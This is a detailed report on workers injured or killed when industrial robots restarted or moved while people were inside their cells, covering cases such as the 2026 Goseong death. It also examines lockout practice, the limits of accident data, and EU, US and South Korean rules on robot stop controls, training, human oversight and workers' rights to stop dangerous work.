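A site can skip the fifth step for years without an accident. Suppose people enter a cell ten times a day, 250 days a year, and one restart in 1,000 goes ahead without anyone checking the cell. That makes 2.5 unchecked restarts a year. If somebody is still inside during one in 50 of these, the robot will restart with a person in the cell about once every 20 years. Most people who work there will never see this happen and may conclude that their routine is safe. Across 100 such cells, it would happen about five times a year.

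### Lockout, and why short jobs escape it

Lockout protects the person inside even if the colleague at the panel makes a mistake. Before going in, workers shut the robot down and cut its power at an isolating switch. Everyone who will enter puts a personal padlock on the switch, attaches a tag with their name and keeps the key. The workers then release or restrain any stored energy, for example by venting compressed air or supporting a raised arm, and try to start the robot to check that it stays off. Nobody can restore the power until everyone has come out and removed their padlock.

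An interlocked gate doesn't offer the same protection. It stops the robot when somebody opens it, but it usually can't detect whether that person has left. A worker who relies on the gate alone depends on everyone outside to keep it open or to check the cell before a reset. According to Layne, the most effective way to prevent accidents with traditional industrial robots is to combine fences and gates with a complete power shutdown and lockout during non-routine work.

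Time is an obvious reason to skip lockout. Suppose a jam takes 30 seconds to clear, and locking out and restarting the robot takes another four minutes. With 12 jams a shift, full lockout adds 48 minutes. At one pallet a minute, that's 48 pallets, which an operator already behind target may not feel free to lose. Moving the isolating switch next to the gate might cut the extra time to one minute per jam, or 12 minutes a shift. Also fixing the cause of half the jams would cut it to six. Only repeating the instruction to lock out would leave the added time at 48 minutes.

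Some jobs also need the power on. A technician who wants to know why an arm misses a box has to see it move, so lockout would prevent the test. This work requires either reduced speed and a handheld enabling device for each person inside the fence, or for the technician to watch from outside. The risk is greatest when someone alternates between watching and adjusting, because the robot needs power while they watch but must be off while they adjust it.

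The person who goes in may not have a padlock either. Maintenance technicians normally get one when they are trained, but anyone on the floor can see a fallen box and step in to pick it up.

### Restarted with someone inside

On 21 September 2026, a palletising robot crushed a contractor's employee in his forties at a factory in Goseong, South Korea, that belongs to Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) gives the account that Ottogi disclosed to investors. Two workers had entered the robot's area to look into a fault. One came out and, thinking the other had too, pressed the reset button. The robot restarted and caught the second man between its arm and a pallet. He had surgery for a fractured spine but developed sepsis and kidney failure, and died four days after the accident.

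Other reports differ on what the man was doing. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) reports that the fault occurred during a test with goods for export. Someone had told the workers to leave before the restart, but the man was still inside tidying products on a pallet. 서울신문's *[속보] 로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026) reports that he had gone underneath the robot to inspect it. It agrees with Ottogi's account that his colleague restarted the machine, mistakenly believing he had left.

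The South Korean labour ministry has since found that nobody had applied lockout or warning tags and that the man's regular job was driving a forklift, not maintaining robots, according to KNN's *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (2026). When KNN reported this on 30 September, the police and the ministry were still investigating why he was working on the robot and whether the site had assigned a supervisor. Neither appears to have announced a result by early December.

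On the evidence so far, at least two conditions for a successful correction were missing. Roles were unclear, since a forklift driver was helping to inspect a robot and the colleague who restarted it did not know where the driver was. The power supply also had no padlock, which would have made the colleague's mistake harmless. If Ottogi's account is exact, there was also a design problem. Pressing "reset" should only clear the stop, but here it apparently set the robot moving, so the colleague had no second step at which to reconsider. The disclosure may have left out a separate press of the start button, and the inquiry should be able to establish whether it did.

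A US worker aged 18 died in much the same way on 2 December 2024. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes how sensors at the entrance stopped the robot when he went in to work on a sensor. While he was cleaning it, a coworker who did not know he was there reset the machine from the control panel. The entrance sensors had worked as intended, but they protected him only until the machine was reset. This was over-reliance on a safeguard, though the employer may have been the one relying on it too much, by allowing people to enter with only the sensors to protect them.

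A fatality report from Michigan State University describes a robot cell where each gate had a key, and workers could presumably keep others from using it to restart the cell by putting a personal lock on it. The man who died had not put his lock on the key. He was kneeling in front of a parts rack when the robot activated, and colleagues later found the gate closed, the key in place and the cell in automatic mode. They tried to move the robot off him with a teach pendant but couldn't.

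Coworkers in Michigan already knew that this robot had problems when its sensors did not detect a part on the rack. Each time that happens, someone has a reason to go in and may forget the lock. The sensor faults do not excuse a missing lock, but if the employer had repaired the sensors, workers would have gone in less often, and even one who sometimes forgot the lock would have been safer.

In January 2025, an industrial robot arm in Queensland, Australia, reactivated, knocked a worker over and pressed down on them, breaking three ribs. According to OWHSP, the state's workplace safety prosecutor, a food packaging manufacturer pleaded guilty to failing in its safety duty, and a court sentenced it in July 2026. In its summary, the prosecutor emphasized the lack of isolation, meaning a way to cut the machine off from its power. Without that, even a careful worker may have no safe way to do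 the job.

### Entering a robot that is running or waiting

People also enter robot cells that they know are live. On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old US employee went into a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the adjustment. The employee watched all three robots complete two cycles without a problem. During the third, the employee entered the area of one robot, which came down, struck the employee's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces this account from a summary by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator.

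The operator had restarted the robots at the employee's request, so there was no misunderstanding about who was inside at the start, but the two had not agreed on what would happen next. They could have agreed that the employee would stay outside and say "stop" before approaching, and that the operator would stop the robots if the employee approached without saying it. The operator would then have had a clear duty to watch the employee as well as the robots. A gate that stopped the robots would have been safer still, because the operator might not have reacted in time.

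OSHA's summary of this death contains nothing about the employee's reasons. The employee had just seen two good cycles and may have become complacent, feeling sure where the robot would be in the third, but may also have noticed something wrong with the sensor, lost track of the cycle or misjudged a distance. The summary therefore supports a conclusion about the missing safeguard much better than one about the employee's state of mind.

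The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot* describes an injury in June 2017 whose cause is also unclear. An employee had entered a cell to adjust guide rails when the robot began a cycle and pinned the employee against a conveyor, puncturing their chest. A colleague might have restarted the robot, or the robot might have been waiting for a signal that arrived while the employee was inside. Lockout would have prevented the injury either way, but the employer would need to know which happened to decide whether to change the training or the software.

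A laser-guided robotic forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant in Washington State in December 2015. According to Layne's summary, the worker was trying to remove debris from the vehicle when it reactivated and crushed them. *Automation/Robot Fatality Narrative* (2018), from the Washington State FACE Program, which investigates deaths at work, shows an example of the debris, a strip of plastic torn from pallet wrapping. Such strips often blocked the vehicles' sensors.

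Many driverless vehicles restart by themselves once their path is clear, so someone who pulls away a strip of wrapping may remove the only thing keeping the vehicle still. Better wrapping would have given people fewer reasons to approach the forks.

#### Two early deaths inside the fence

In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, went to repair a robot by climbing over its safety fence instead of opening it, which would have cut the power. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, reports that Urada accidentally activated the robot, which crushed him. His colleagues did not know the controls, or that opening the fence would turn the robot off, and had to look on until someone managed to shut it down.

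In July 1984, a hydraulic robot in the United States pinned a 34-year-old operator against a pole. He had 15 years of experience in die casting (forming metal parts in a mould), but according to Posch he had finished a one-week robotics course only three weeks earlier. He had gone in to clean up scrap metal, and the back of the robot, which he had apparently thought was safe, crushed him. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from CDC, the US public health agency, notes that the robot went through 27 programmed steps in about a minute. Someone watching the front of the arm could easily have missed where the back would go.

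The CDC also found that the operator had been trained on the danger of entering, but that coworkers had seen him do it before. The safety rail around the robot had an interlocked gate but also openings. By asking the coworkers, an employer could have learned before any accident that people were getting in without using the gate, and closed the gaps.

### When someone changes the software or the task

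Reprogramming a robot can endanger workers whose own tasks haven't changed. On 24 May 2019, a US employee was labeling pallets in an area that an automated guided vehicle's software had previously excluded. Somebody had changed the software to mark the area as "free". The vehicle set down a pallet of tiles there and pinned her against another pallet. A coworker tried the emergency stop on the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The employee dislocated and fractured her hip, according to the OSHA summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*.

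The vehicle appears to have followed its instructions. The mistake was in the change to the map, and the employee could not have seen it by looking at the vehicle or the floor. Training her to watch the robot more closely would have been a weak remedy, because she had learned from experience that it did not put pallets there.

Whoever marked the area as free either did not know that people worked there or did not make sure they had moved, so the roles around the change were clearly inadequate. The control also failed, though OSHA's summary does not include the reason. Even a working emergency stop would not have freed her if the vehicle had already pinned her.

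A site can protect people by treating such changes like a restart. The person who edits the map walks through the affected area, tells everyone who works there, and has someone else confirm that the area is empty. The first vehicle then makes a slow trial run without a load, with a person beside the route who can stop it. This might take 20 minutes, which is little time for a change that may stay in place for months. The site also needs to test the stop buttons regularly, because workers usually discover a broken one only in an emergency.

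Even without new software, a fault can shift a task from robots to a worker while the robots keep running in the area where he has to do it. Layne places the first US robot death at a car plant in 1979. Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford factory in Michigan, had to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system had a fault. He climbed into a storage rack where the robotic transfer vehicles were still running, and one of them struck him from behind. Nobody found him for half an hour.

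### What "unsafe behaviour" can hide

Lee and colleagues assigned each of the 369 Korean accidents one direct cause. They attributed 237 (64 percent) to unsafe behaviour and the other 132 to unsafe conditions. Of the 237, they attributed 148 to people going near dangerous places or parts, 63 to excessive action or movement, and 13 to "random operation by others", such as a colleague starting the robot.

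The label in these figures describes what someone did just before the injury but gives little information about why, so the figures are not enough for a manager to conclude that workers are to blame for two accidents in three. A maintenance worker has to go near dangerous parts because that is where the fault is. Whether this is unsafe depends on whether the power is off, who can turn it back on and how much time the employer allows.

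Because each accident gets only one label, investigators also have to choose between several true descriptions. The Goseong accident could fit any of the following.

| Fact that the investigator puts first | Label the accident might get |
|---|---|
| The man was still in the robot's area | Unsafe behaviour: going near a dangerous place |
| His colleague pressed "reset" without checking | Unsafe behaviour: random operation by others |
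| Nobody had locked out the robot | Unsafe condition: no effective isolation |
| A forklift driver was helping to inspect a robot | Poor organisation: unclear roles |
| The reset apparently started the robot | Poor design: reset and start not separate |

The choice of label matters because the first two suggest more training or discipline, while the others suggest padlocks, a clear statement of who may work on the robot, or a change to its controls. Any of these last three would also protect workers who make the same mistake again.

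Lee and colleagues link entry into dangerous places to heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines. They link random operation by others to vague job descriptions, missing procedures and poor communication. This supports the case for clear roles, but only as an interpretation, because they write that such pressures are "thought to" cause the behaviour and do not compare workplaces with and without clear job descriptions. Their category of inadequate physical capability covers 335 cases and is so broad that it hardly helps to distinguish one accident from another.

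The distinction between unsafe behaviour and unsafe conditions is also unclear. The 132 accidents attributed to unsafe conditions include 35 under "maloperation", which Lee and colleagues describe as covering both errors by workers and malfunctions of robots. Another researcher could reasonably have counted some of these as unsafe behaviour, which would have raised the 64 percent figure. Counting accidents such as Goseong under unsafe conditions would have lowered it.

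Employers can overlook the same problems before an accident. Lee and colleagues examined a risk assessment for installing a robot that flips glass panels, a job in which a worker tests the robot from inside its barriers. The assessment listed 33 hazards: 22 mechanical, one electrical, seven ergonomic and three in the work environment. Lee and colleagues found nothing in it about how the work was organised or the stress on workers. An assessment like this might include the risk of a crushed hand but omit the risk that a colleague starts the robot too early.

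Workers do sometimes behave unsafely, as Urada did when he climbed a fence. But blaming every accident on management would be as wrong as blaming every one on the person nearest the robot. A useful investigation also identifies what would have stopped the robot even if everyone had made the same choices.

A company's written report that it has fixed safety problems does not prove that its workplace is safe. In September 2026, twelve days before the Goseong accident, South Korea's labour minister made an unannounced visit to a manufacturer in Ansan. The company had reported in writing that it had fixed the problems found in an April inspection. 헤럴드경제 미주판 reported that a robot there was running with its guard door open, and that the ministry would recheck 500 workplaces it considered at risk.

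### Why the counts do not give a rate

The number of deaths counted depends on how researchers search for them. The US census had no separate code for robots in the years Layne studied, so he searched its descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and then checked the results. He believes that this missed some deaths. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* (Lee, Jheng and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier count of 61 deaths from the same census between 1992 and 2015. Layne counted 41 over a period two years longer, so the two counts must have used different definitions or methods.

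Accident titles can also be misleading. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include an employee "Killed When Entangled In Machine" and another who lost a finger when "Caught In Machinery". Searching only the titles for robots would miss both. A broad search, however, picks up irrelevant cases. Suresh and colleagues began with 2,399 possible claims, and fewer than half remained after three reviewers examined the descriptions.

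The type of robot is just as hard to identify. Suresh and colleagues classed about three-quarters of their claims as involving robot arms in "collaborative applications", a category that includes welding and material handling. Their data begin in 2001, years before cobots became common, so many of these arms were probably ordinary industrial robots. The figure is therefore not good evidence that cobots cause most injuries.

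Records are even less informative about over-reliance. An investigator can photograph a missing padlock but cannot tell from the scene whether the dead worker trusted the robot too much. Compensation claims typically describe the accident in one to three sentences, which leaves little room to explain who had agreed to do what. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis by Sanders and colleagues of 77 incidents that employers reported to OSHA from 2015 to 2022, calls for more structured and detailed descriptions. In CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, investigators ask for a standard way to classify robot injuries or risks. A few extra questions on the form, such as who started the robot and whether they knew someone was inside, would make it possible to count accidents like the one in Goseong.

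The largest gap is in data on how many hours people spend near robots and on which tasks. Maintenance accounted for 43 percent of the Korean accidents. If it made up 5 percent of the hours people spent near robots, an hour of maintenance would be about 14 times as dangerous as an hour of other work. If it made up 40 percent, the two would be almost equally dangerous. Nobody appears to have measured the real share. It was probably small, since production runs all day and repairs do not, but the accident count can't confirm this.

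Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. US deaths stayed between seven and nine in each of Layne's five periods, while worldwide installations of industrial robots grew from about 50,000 a year to 400,000. In Ohio, annual claims fell by 51 percent over the 20 years. OSHA cites an estimate of more than 2 million robots in workplaces worldwide by the end of 2018, and 40,000 new ones in the United States that year. These figures suggest that the risk per robot has fallen, perhaps because of better safeguards. But the number of robots is a poor measure of hours of exposure, because one robot may run behind a fence for weeks without anyone going in, while another jams ten times a shift.

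Ohio's state insurance fund covers only about two-thirds of the state's workers, and some employers insure themselves. If large factories left the fund, claims would fall even if the factories became no safer. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that South Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, which are mostly rich economies. But South Korea also uses unusually many robots for its size. Its robots could be more dangerous, or its workers could spend more time near them.

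Accident records also leave out the times when the checks worked. If a worker finds a colleague behind a stack of boxes and waits before pressing "start", nobody files a claim. To learn how well a restart check works, a site would have to record these cases as well as the accidents.

Much of the necessary information is easy to collect. Many robot cells can already log when a gate opens, when someone resets the system and when the arm restarts. A site could add how many people went in, whether they used their locks and whether anyone was still inside when a colleague wanted to restart. Suppose it recorded 2,500 entries in a year, with locks missing from 200 of them, and two restarts that someone called off just in time. People would have skipped lockout on 8 percent of entries, and the site could look at which jobs these were before anyone got hurt.

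## What the law requires of manufacturers and employers

Laws on robots at work are either product laws, which bind the manufacturer and cover the machine as it leaves the factory, or workplace laws, which bind the employer and cover how people use it. An employer can therefore break the law by failing to teach workers how to stop a robot, even if the robot meets every product rule.

A law can give a worker who notices a robot's mistake a control that works, training, authority to use the control, and protection from punishment afterwards. None of the laws below provides all four when a worker thinks a robot is wrong but nobody is in immediate danger.

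### What manufacturers must build

The main EU product law for robots is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Unlike a directive, it applies in every member state without having to be written into national law.

The law requires a robot to have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and stopping must take priority over starting. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the robot. If machines work together, their stop controls must also be able to halt any related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. An emergency stop must end the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks, which will be hard to achieve with a humanoid that falls over when it loses power.

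Before a restart, the person at the controls must be able to check that the danger zones are empty, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is inside. If neither is possible, the robot must give a warning that leaves people time to get out or to prevent the start. Manufacturers must also fit isolating switches, with a way to lock them if reconnecting the power could endanger someone.

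Extra rules cover machines with "self-evolving behaviour", roughly meaning behaviour that changes as the machine learns. Such a machine may not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times so that it stays safe. This is the closest the regulation comes to letting people override a robot's decision, but it concerns only safety, so it would not help a worker whose robot is packing the wrong order. The rule also does not specify who may make the correction, so a manufacturer could perhaps comply by letting only its own technicians do so. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a neural network that learned its movements before delivery and has not changed since.

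Where relevant, these machines must also give operators understandable information about what they are going to do and why. A light on the part that a robot arm is about to grip would meet some of this requirement. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the decisions of the robot's safety software and keep the data for a year, but only to prove compliance to a national authority that asks for it. The rule gives an injured worker no right to see the data.

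The European Union sets rules for remotely supervising driverless trucks and other autonomous mobile machinery. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of what the vehicle is doing, and an alert when a danger requires intervention. The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the vehicle, start it, or move it to a safe position. If the function is off, the vehicle must not be able to run.

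These limits keep control room staff from driving a truck they cannot see. They also prevent a supervisor from using this function to send a pallet of solvent to bay 21 instead of bay 12, so the dispatcher needs a separate way to change the order. Remote restarts still carry risks because the supervisor may start a vehicle after seeing the area only indirectly, for example on camera.

Manufacturers must also consider the operator's mental strain. The ergonomic principles include avoiding a pace set by the machine and avoiding monitoring that requires long concentration. Both are consistent with the experiments on pace and attention, but a manufacturer has little influence over an employer who later raises the output target or asks one person to watch ten robots. The manual must also contain instructions for training operators "if necessary", but the manufacturer has no duty to check that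 anyone receives the training.

Robots already at work are the largest exception. A robot sold in 2025 does not have to meet the new rules, and it could easily run until 2035. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, and the modification can be digital. But a change counts only if it creates or increases a risk that requires new guards or protective devices tied into the safety control system, or new measures for stability or strength. Marking an area as free on a driverless vehicle's map, as someone did before the 2019 accident with the pallet of tiles, might not count, even though it can put a colleague in the vehicle's path.

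Technical standards such as ISO 10218 are voluntary, but once the EU has listed a standard as harmonised, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer who prefers another solution has to show that it meets those requirements. Such standards deal with the robot and its installation, and give the operator no authority.

### Overseers with authority

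The EU's AI Act of 2024 has more to offer on people. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, although these duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must enable the people assigned to oversee them to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

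- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

Article 14 is unusual for a law in mentioning over-reliance. It also distinguishes overriding and reversing a decision from stopping the system. It does not provide a way to question a decision, so an overseer who is unsure must either accept or reject the output unless the employer adds another option.

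*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that authorities will find it hard to enforce the duty to make people aware of automation bias, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the experiment with the simulated life-support system, most of the students who had only heard a warning still overlooked the first missed alarm, which supports doubts about relying on awareness. An inspector could check whether a manual contains a warning, but checking whether the warning had any effect would be much harder.

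The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system, and so to most employers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If an employer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used according to its instructions, the employer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

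Article 26 meets the conditions for a successful correction better than any rule about machines can, because it requires the employer to name an overseer and give that person the skill and the right to act. But it covers only the people the employer chooses. If the dispatcher is the overseer, Article 26 entitles the worker in the aisle who can smell the solvent only to be told that the system exists. The Act also applies EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but this would not protect an overseer who overrides a system and turns out to be wrong, because that person has not reported a breach.

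### What changed in July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products covered by the Section A laws must meet the Act's requirements directly. For products covered by the Section B laws, lawmakers write equivalent requirements into the product laws instead.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from the first list to the second. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. It requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules that the Commission adopts itself but that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. These acts must apply no later than 2 August 2028.

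| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery leaves the list of products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to AI used in employment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products still on the first list, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

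The argument for the change is that manufacturers should not have to prove the same thing twice. According to EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks in Europe, manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

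European trade unions object that the change was unnecessary and leaves workers waiting. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift driver whose AI-controlled emergency brake does not recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani fear that the Commission will carry over only a weakened version of the safeguards, and argue that standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They want a clear timetable and replacement rules well before 2028.

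The regulation gives them some support. One recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose) describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", and lists ways companies can already combine the paperwork. Another recital, on machinery, warns of possible overlaps. The European Union could perhaps have dealt with these overlaps through guidance, as it plans to do for products that stay on the first list.

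The objection is weaker where Ståhl and Romani write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations at present. They are right about data governance and bias, but the regulation does require an outside body to be involved in assessing safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. It also requires self-evolving machines to stay correctable and to record safety decisions. In the forklift example, a national authority might therefore be able to obtain a record, but the recording rule would give the driver and the safety representative no right to it.

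The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in every kind of product by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028, so machinery would have had the same delay had it stayed on the first list. If the Commission misses its deadline, however, the rules will apply automatically to other products but not yet to machinery.

The omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery requirements must reflect. The list includes Article 14 and the articles on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, but it omits Article 26. Manufacturers may therefore have to let an overseer override the safety-related AI in future robots, while no rule carried over from the AI Act requires employers to appoint an overseer, train them or give them authority. National workplace law might fill some of this gap, but its duties are more general.

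Even the full AI Act would have covered few of the decisions that workers want to correct. AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and if the law also requires a third-party assessment. A vision system that stops an arm when a person comes near could qualify. A model that decides how to grip a box probably would not, because under the omnibus a system meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance does not fulfil a safety function. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, so a model that could choose a bad grip on a heavy load might be borderline. Ståhl and Romani worry that lawmakers could narrow the definition further and exclude AI-supported braking, although braking to avoid a collision clearly fits the current wording.

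The omnibus also weakened a general training duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they have to take measures to help staff develop it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union gives the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. Read literally, the Act now exempts high-risk AI in machinery even from this weaker duty, but still applies the duty to a robot's less critical AI. It would make little sense for an employer to train people only on the less critical part.

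### Software that assigns tasks to people

AI can also be high-risk because of its use, and employment is one of the listed uses. Moving machinery to another list does not change this, so software that assigns tasks to workers can still be high-risk even if it also directs robots.

The category includes systems that allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour, traits or characteristics, or that monitor and evaluate performance. The Commission published draft guidelines on it in May 2026. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in its *Employment Spotlight* that the guidelines also cover freelancers, platform workers and the self-employed. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, reports that the Commission presumes shift-scheduling algorithms are high-risk.

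The basis for an assignment therefore matters more than whether software made it. The following examples apply the legal wording to a warehouse, and a court might disagree with some of them.

| What the software does | Probably high-risk under the employment category? |
|---|---|
| Chooses a bay for a pallet | No, because it makes no decision about a person |
| Sends the next order to whichever workstation is free | No, unless it also draws on data about the worker |
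| Gives the largest orders to the fastest pickers | Yes, because it uses individual behaviour |
| Gives the next lift to the robot because the worker's posture shows strain | Quite possibly, because it uses a personal characteristic |
| Ranks packers by output | Yes, because it evaluates performance |

DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* also mentions exceptions under Article 6(3) of the Act for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The exceptions do not apply to systems that profile people.

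When the employment category applies, a warehouse needs an overseer who is able, trained and authorised to override or reverse an assignment. If the software kept sending a packer to the most tiring workstation, the packer could take the problem to the overseer. If a decision based on such a system significantly affects the packer's health, safety or fundamental rights, the Act also gives the packer a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

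Many workplaces may wait a long time before the AI Act requires them to appoint an overseer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already in use. A supplier that has sold even one unit of a model before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. A warehouse that buys that model in 2029 could therefore have no duty under the Act to appoint an overseer for it.

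### Training and leaving danger in the EU

Workplace law covers old robots as well as new ones. In the EU, it is based on the 1989 Framework Directive (89/391), which each member state has implemented in its own laws.

Employers must give every worker adequate safety training, specific to their job, when they are hired or transferred and when new equipment or technology arrives. They must adapt the training to new risks and repeat it periodically if necessary. The training must take place during working hours at no cost to the worker. An employer who installs a palletising robot cannot rely on a job sheet from before it arrived. But the directive does not specify the content of the training, so a short talk with no practice in handling faults might pass an inspection, even though in experiments, people trained this way often missed faults.

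Employers planning new technology must also consult workers or their representatives about its consequences for safety and health, but this consultation does not give workers a veto.

The directive allows workers to leave their workstation when danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable, and the employer must not put them at a disadvantage for leaving. If danger is serious and imminent and workers cannot reach their supervisor, they must be able to take appropriate steps to protect themselves or others, as far as their knowledge and equipment allow. The employer may not hold these steps against them unless they acted carelessly or negligently.

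The right to take steps against danger is more useful near a robot than the right to leave. A worker who sees an arm start moving towards a colleague can press the emergency stop, and is legally protected even if the danger turns out to have been smaller than it looked. The exception for carelessness could still make some workers hesitate, since it is hard to know in two seconds how a manager will judge the decision.

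### Refusal, lockout and the general duty in the United States

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970.

A regulation under that law gives workers the right to refuse dangerous work, but only under strict conditions. The worker must act in good faith, and a reasonable person in the same position would have to see a real danger of death or serious injury. There must be too little time to remove the danger through normal channels, such as an OSHA inspection. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to correct the danger. A worker punished for refusing generally has only 30 days to complain to OSHA.

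The Supreme Court upheld this regulation in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* in 1980. Two maintenance workers at an appliance factory had refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen beneath overhead conveyors, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it to his death. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. The death made their fear easy to justify, but a worker who thinks a robot "has been moving strangely" will seldom have evidence that strong.

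The lockout rule gives workers more power, but only during servicing and maintenance, which includes clearing jams. Employers must provide the locks, written procedures and training, and must inspect the procedures at least once a year. Normally, only the person who put a lock on a switch may remove it, so any worker whose lock is on the switch can prevent a restart. The rule exempts minor, routine tasks during production, but only if another measure protects the worker effectively. An employer who treats every 30-second jam as minor and relies only on an open gate for protection could easily break the rule.

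When no specific rule covers a hazard, OSHA can use the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA must also show that a feasible remedy existed. The American robot standard, R15.06, whose 2025 edition adopts ISO 10218, is voluntary, so OSHA cannot penalise a company simply for departing from it. But OSHA can cite it as evidence that the industry knew of a hazard and had a workable solution. R15.06 may therefore matter most after an accident, when OSHA asks what the employer should have done.

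US labour law also gives most private-sector employees some protection when they protest together about working conditions, with or without a union. If five packers jointly complain that a robot sets a dangerous pace, their employer generally may not punish them for it. Protection is much less certain for a single operator who stops the robot because of doubts about a stack.

### Punishing managers in South Korea

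South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022 and has covered most businesses with five or more employees since January 2024. If a worker dies because senior managers neglected their safety duties, a court can sentence those responsible to at least a year in prison or fine them up to 1 billion won. It can also fine the company up to 5 billion won.

Managers must set up a safety system with a budget and staff, check regularly that it works, and have a procedure for hearing workers' views on safety. They must also have a plan for imminent danger that includes stopping work and evacuating people. These duties also cover contractors' employees if the company actually controls the equipment or the site, which could matter in the inquiry into the Goseong death.

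The Act gives an operator no new control and no personal right to use one. It works indirectly, by exposing the people who set production targets to much heavier penalties after a fatal accident. A chief executive who fears prison may encourage workers to stop robots, or may focus on producing documents that prove the company had a safety system. The penalties apply only after a death or other serious harm, so the Act does little for a worker whose manager reprimands them for a needless stop.

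Korean rules also require employers to stop a robot during repair, inspection or cleaning inside its range, and to prevent anyone else from operating the start switch, for example by locking the switch or attaching a warning sign. Work with robots requires special training that includes what to do when something goes wrong. The Occupational Safety and Health Act also lets workers stop work and leave if an accident is imminent, and forbids employers to punish them if they had reasonable grounds.

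### Escaping a danger and contesting a decision

The table compares the rights each law gives people who work beside robots. It leaves out collective agreements and company rules, which can add to these rights.

| Law | Control | Training | Authority | Protection from reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Stop controls, lockable isolation, correction of self-evolving machines | Instructions for training, if necessary | None | None |
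| EU AI Act, for employment systems from December 2027 | Override, reverse and stop | For appointed overseers | For appointed overseers | For reporting breaches |
| EU Framework Directive | No specific control | For every worker, including on new technology | To leave or take steps in serious and imminent danger | In those situations |
| US safety law | Guards and energy isolation | On lockout and some other hazards | To keep a personal lock in place during servicing | For complaints and narrowly defined refusals |
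| Korean Serious Accidents Punishment Act | None directly | Through managers' general duties | None for individual workers | None specific to stopping a robot |
| Other Korean safety rules | Locked or tagged start switch during repairs | Special training for robot work | To stop work if an accident is imminent | If there were reasonable grounds |

The rights to authority and protection depend mostly on danger, usually imminent danger. Suppose a worker sees a robot carrying solvent to bay 12 at two in the afternoon, and the heaters near the bay come on at six. A fire is possible, but the worker has four hours to call a supervisor. A worker who stops the robot and redirects the pallet probably cannot rely on the right to escape danger in any of these countries, because the danger is not yet imminent. If the manager calls the stop unjustified, the worker has to depend on company policy, a union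 or general employment law.

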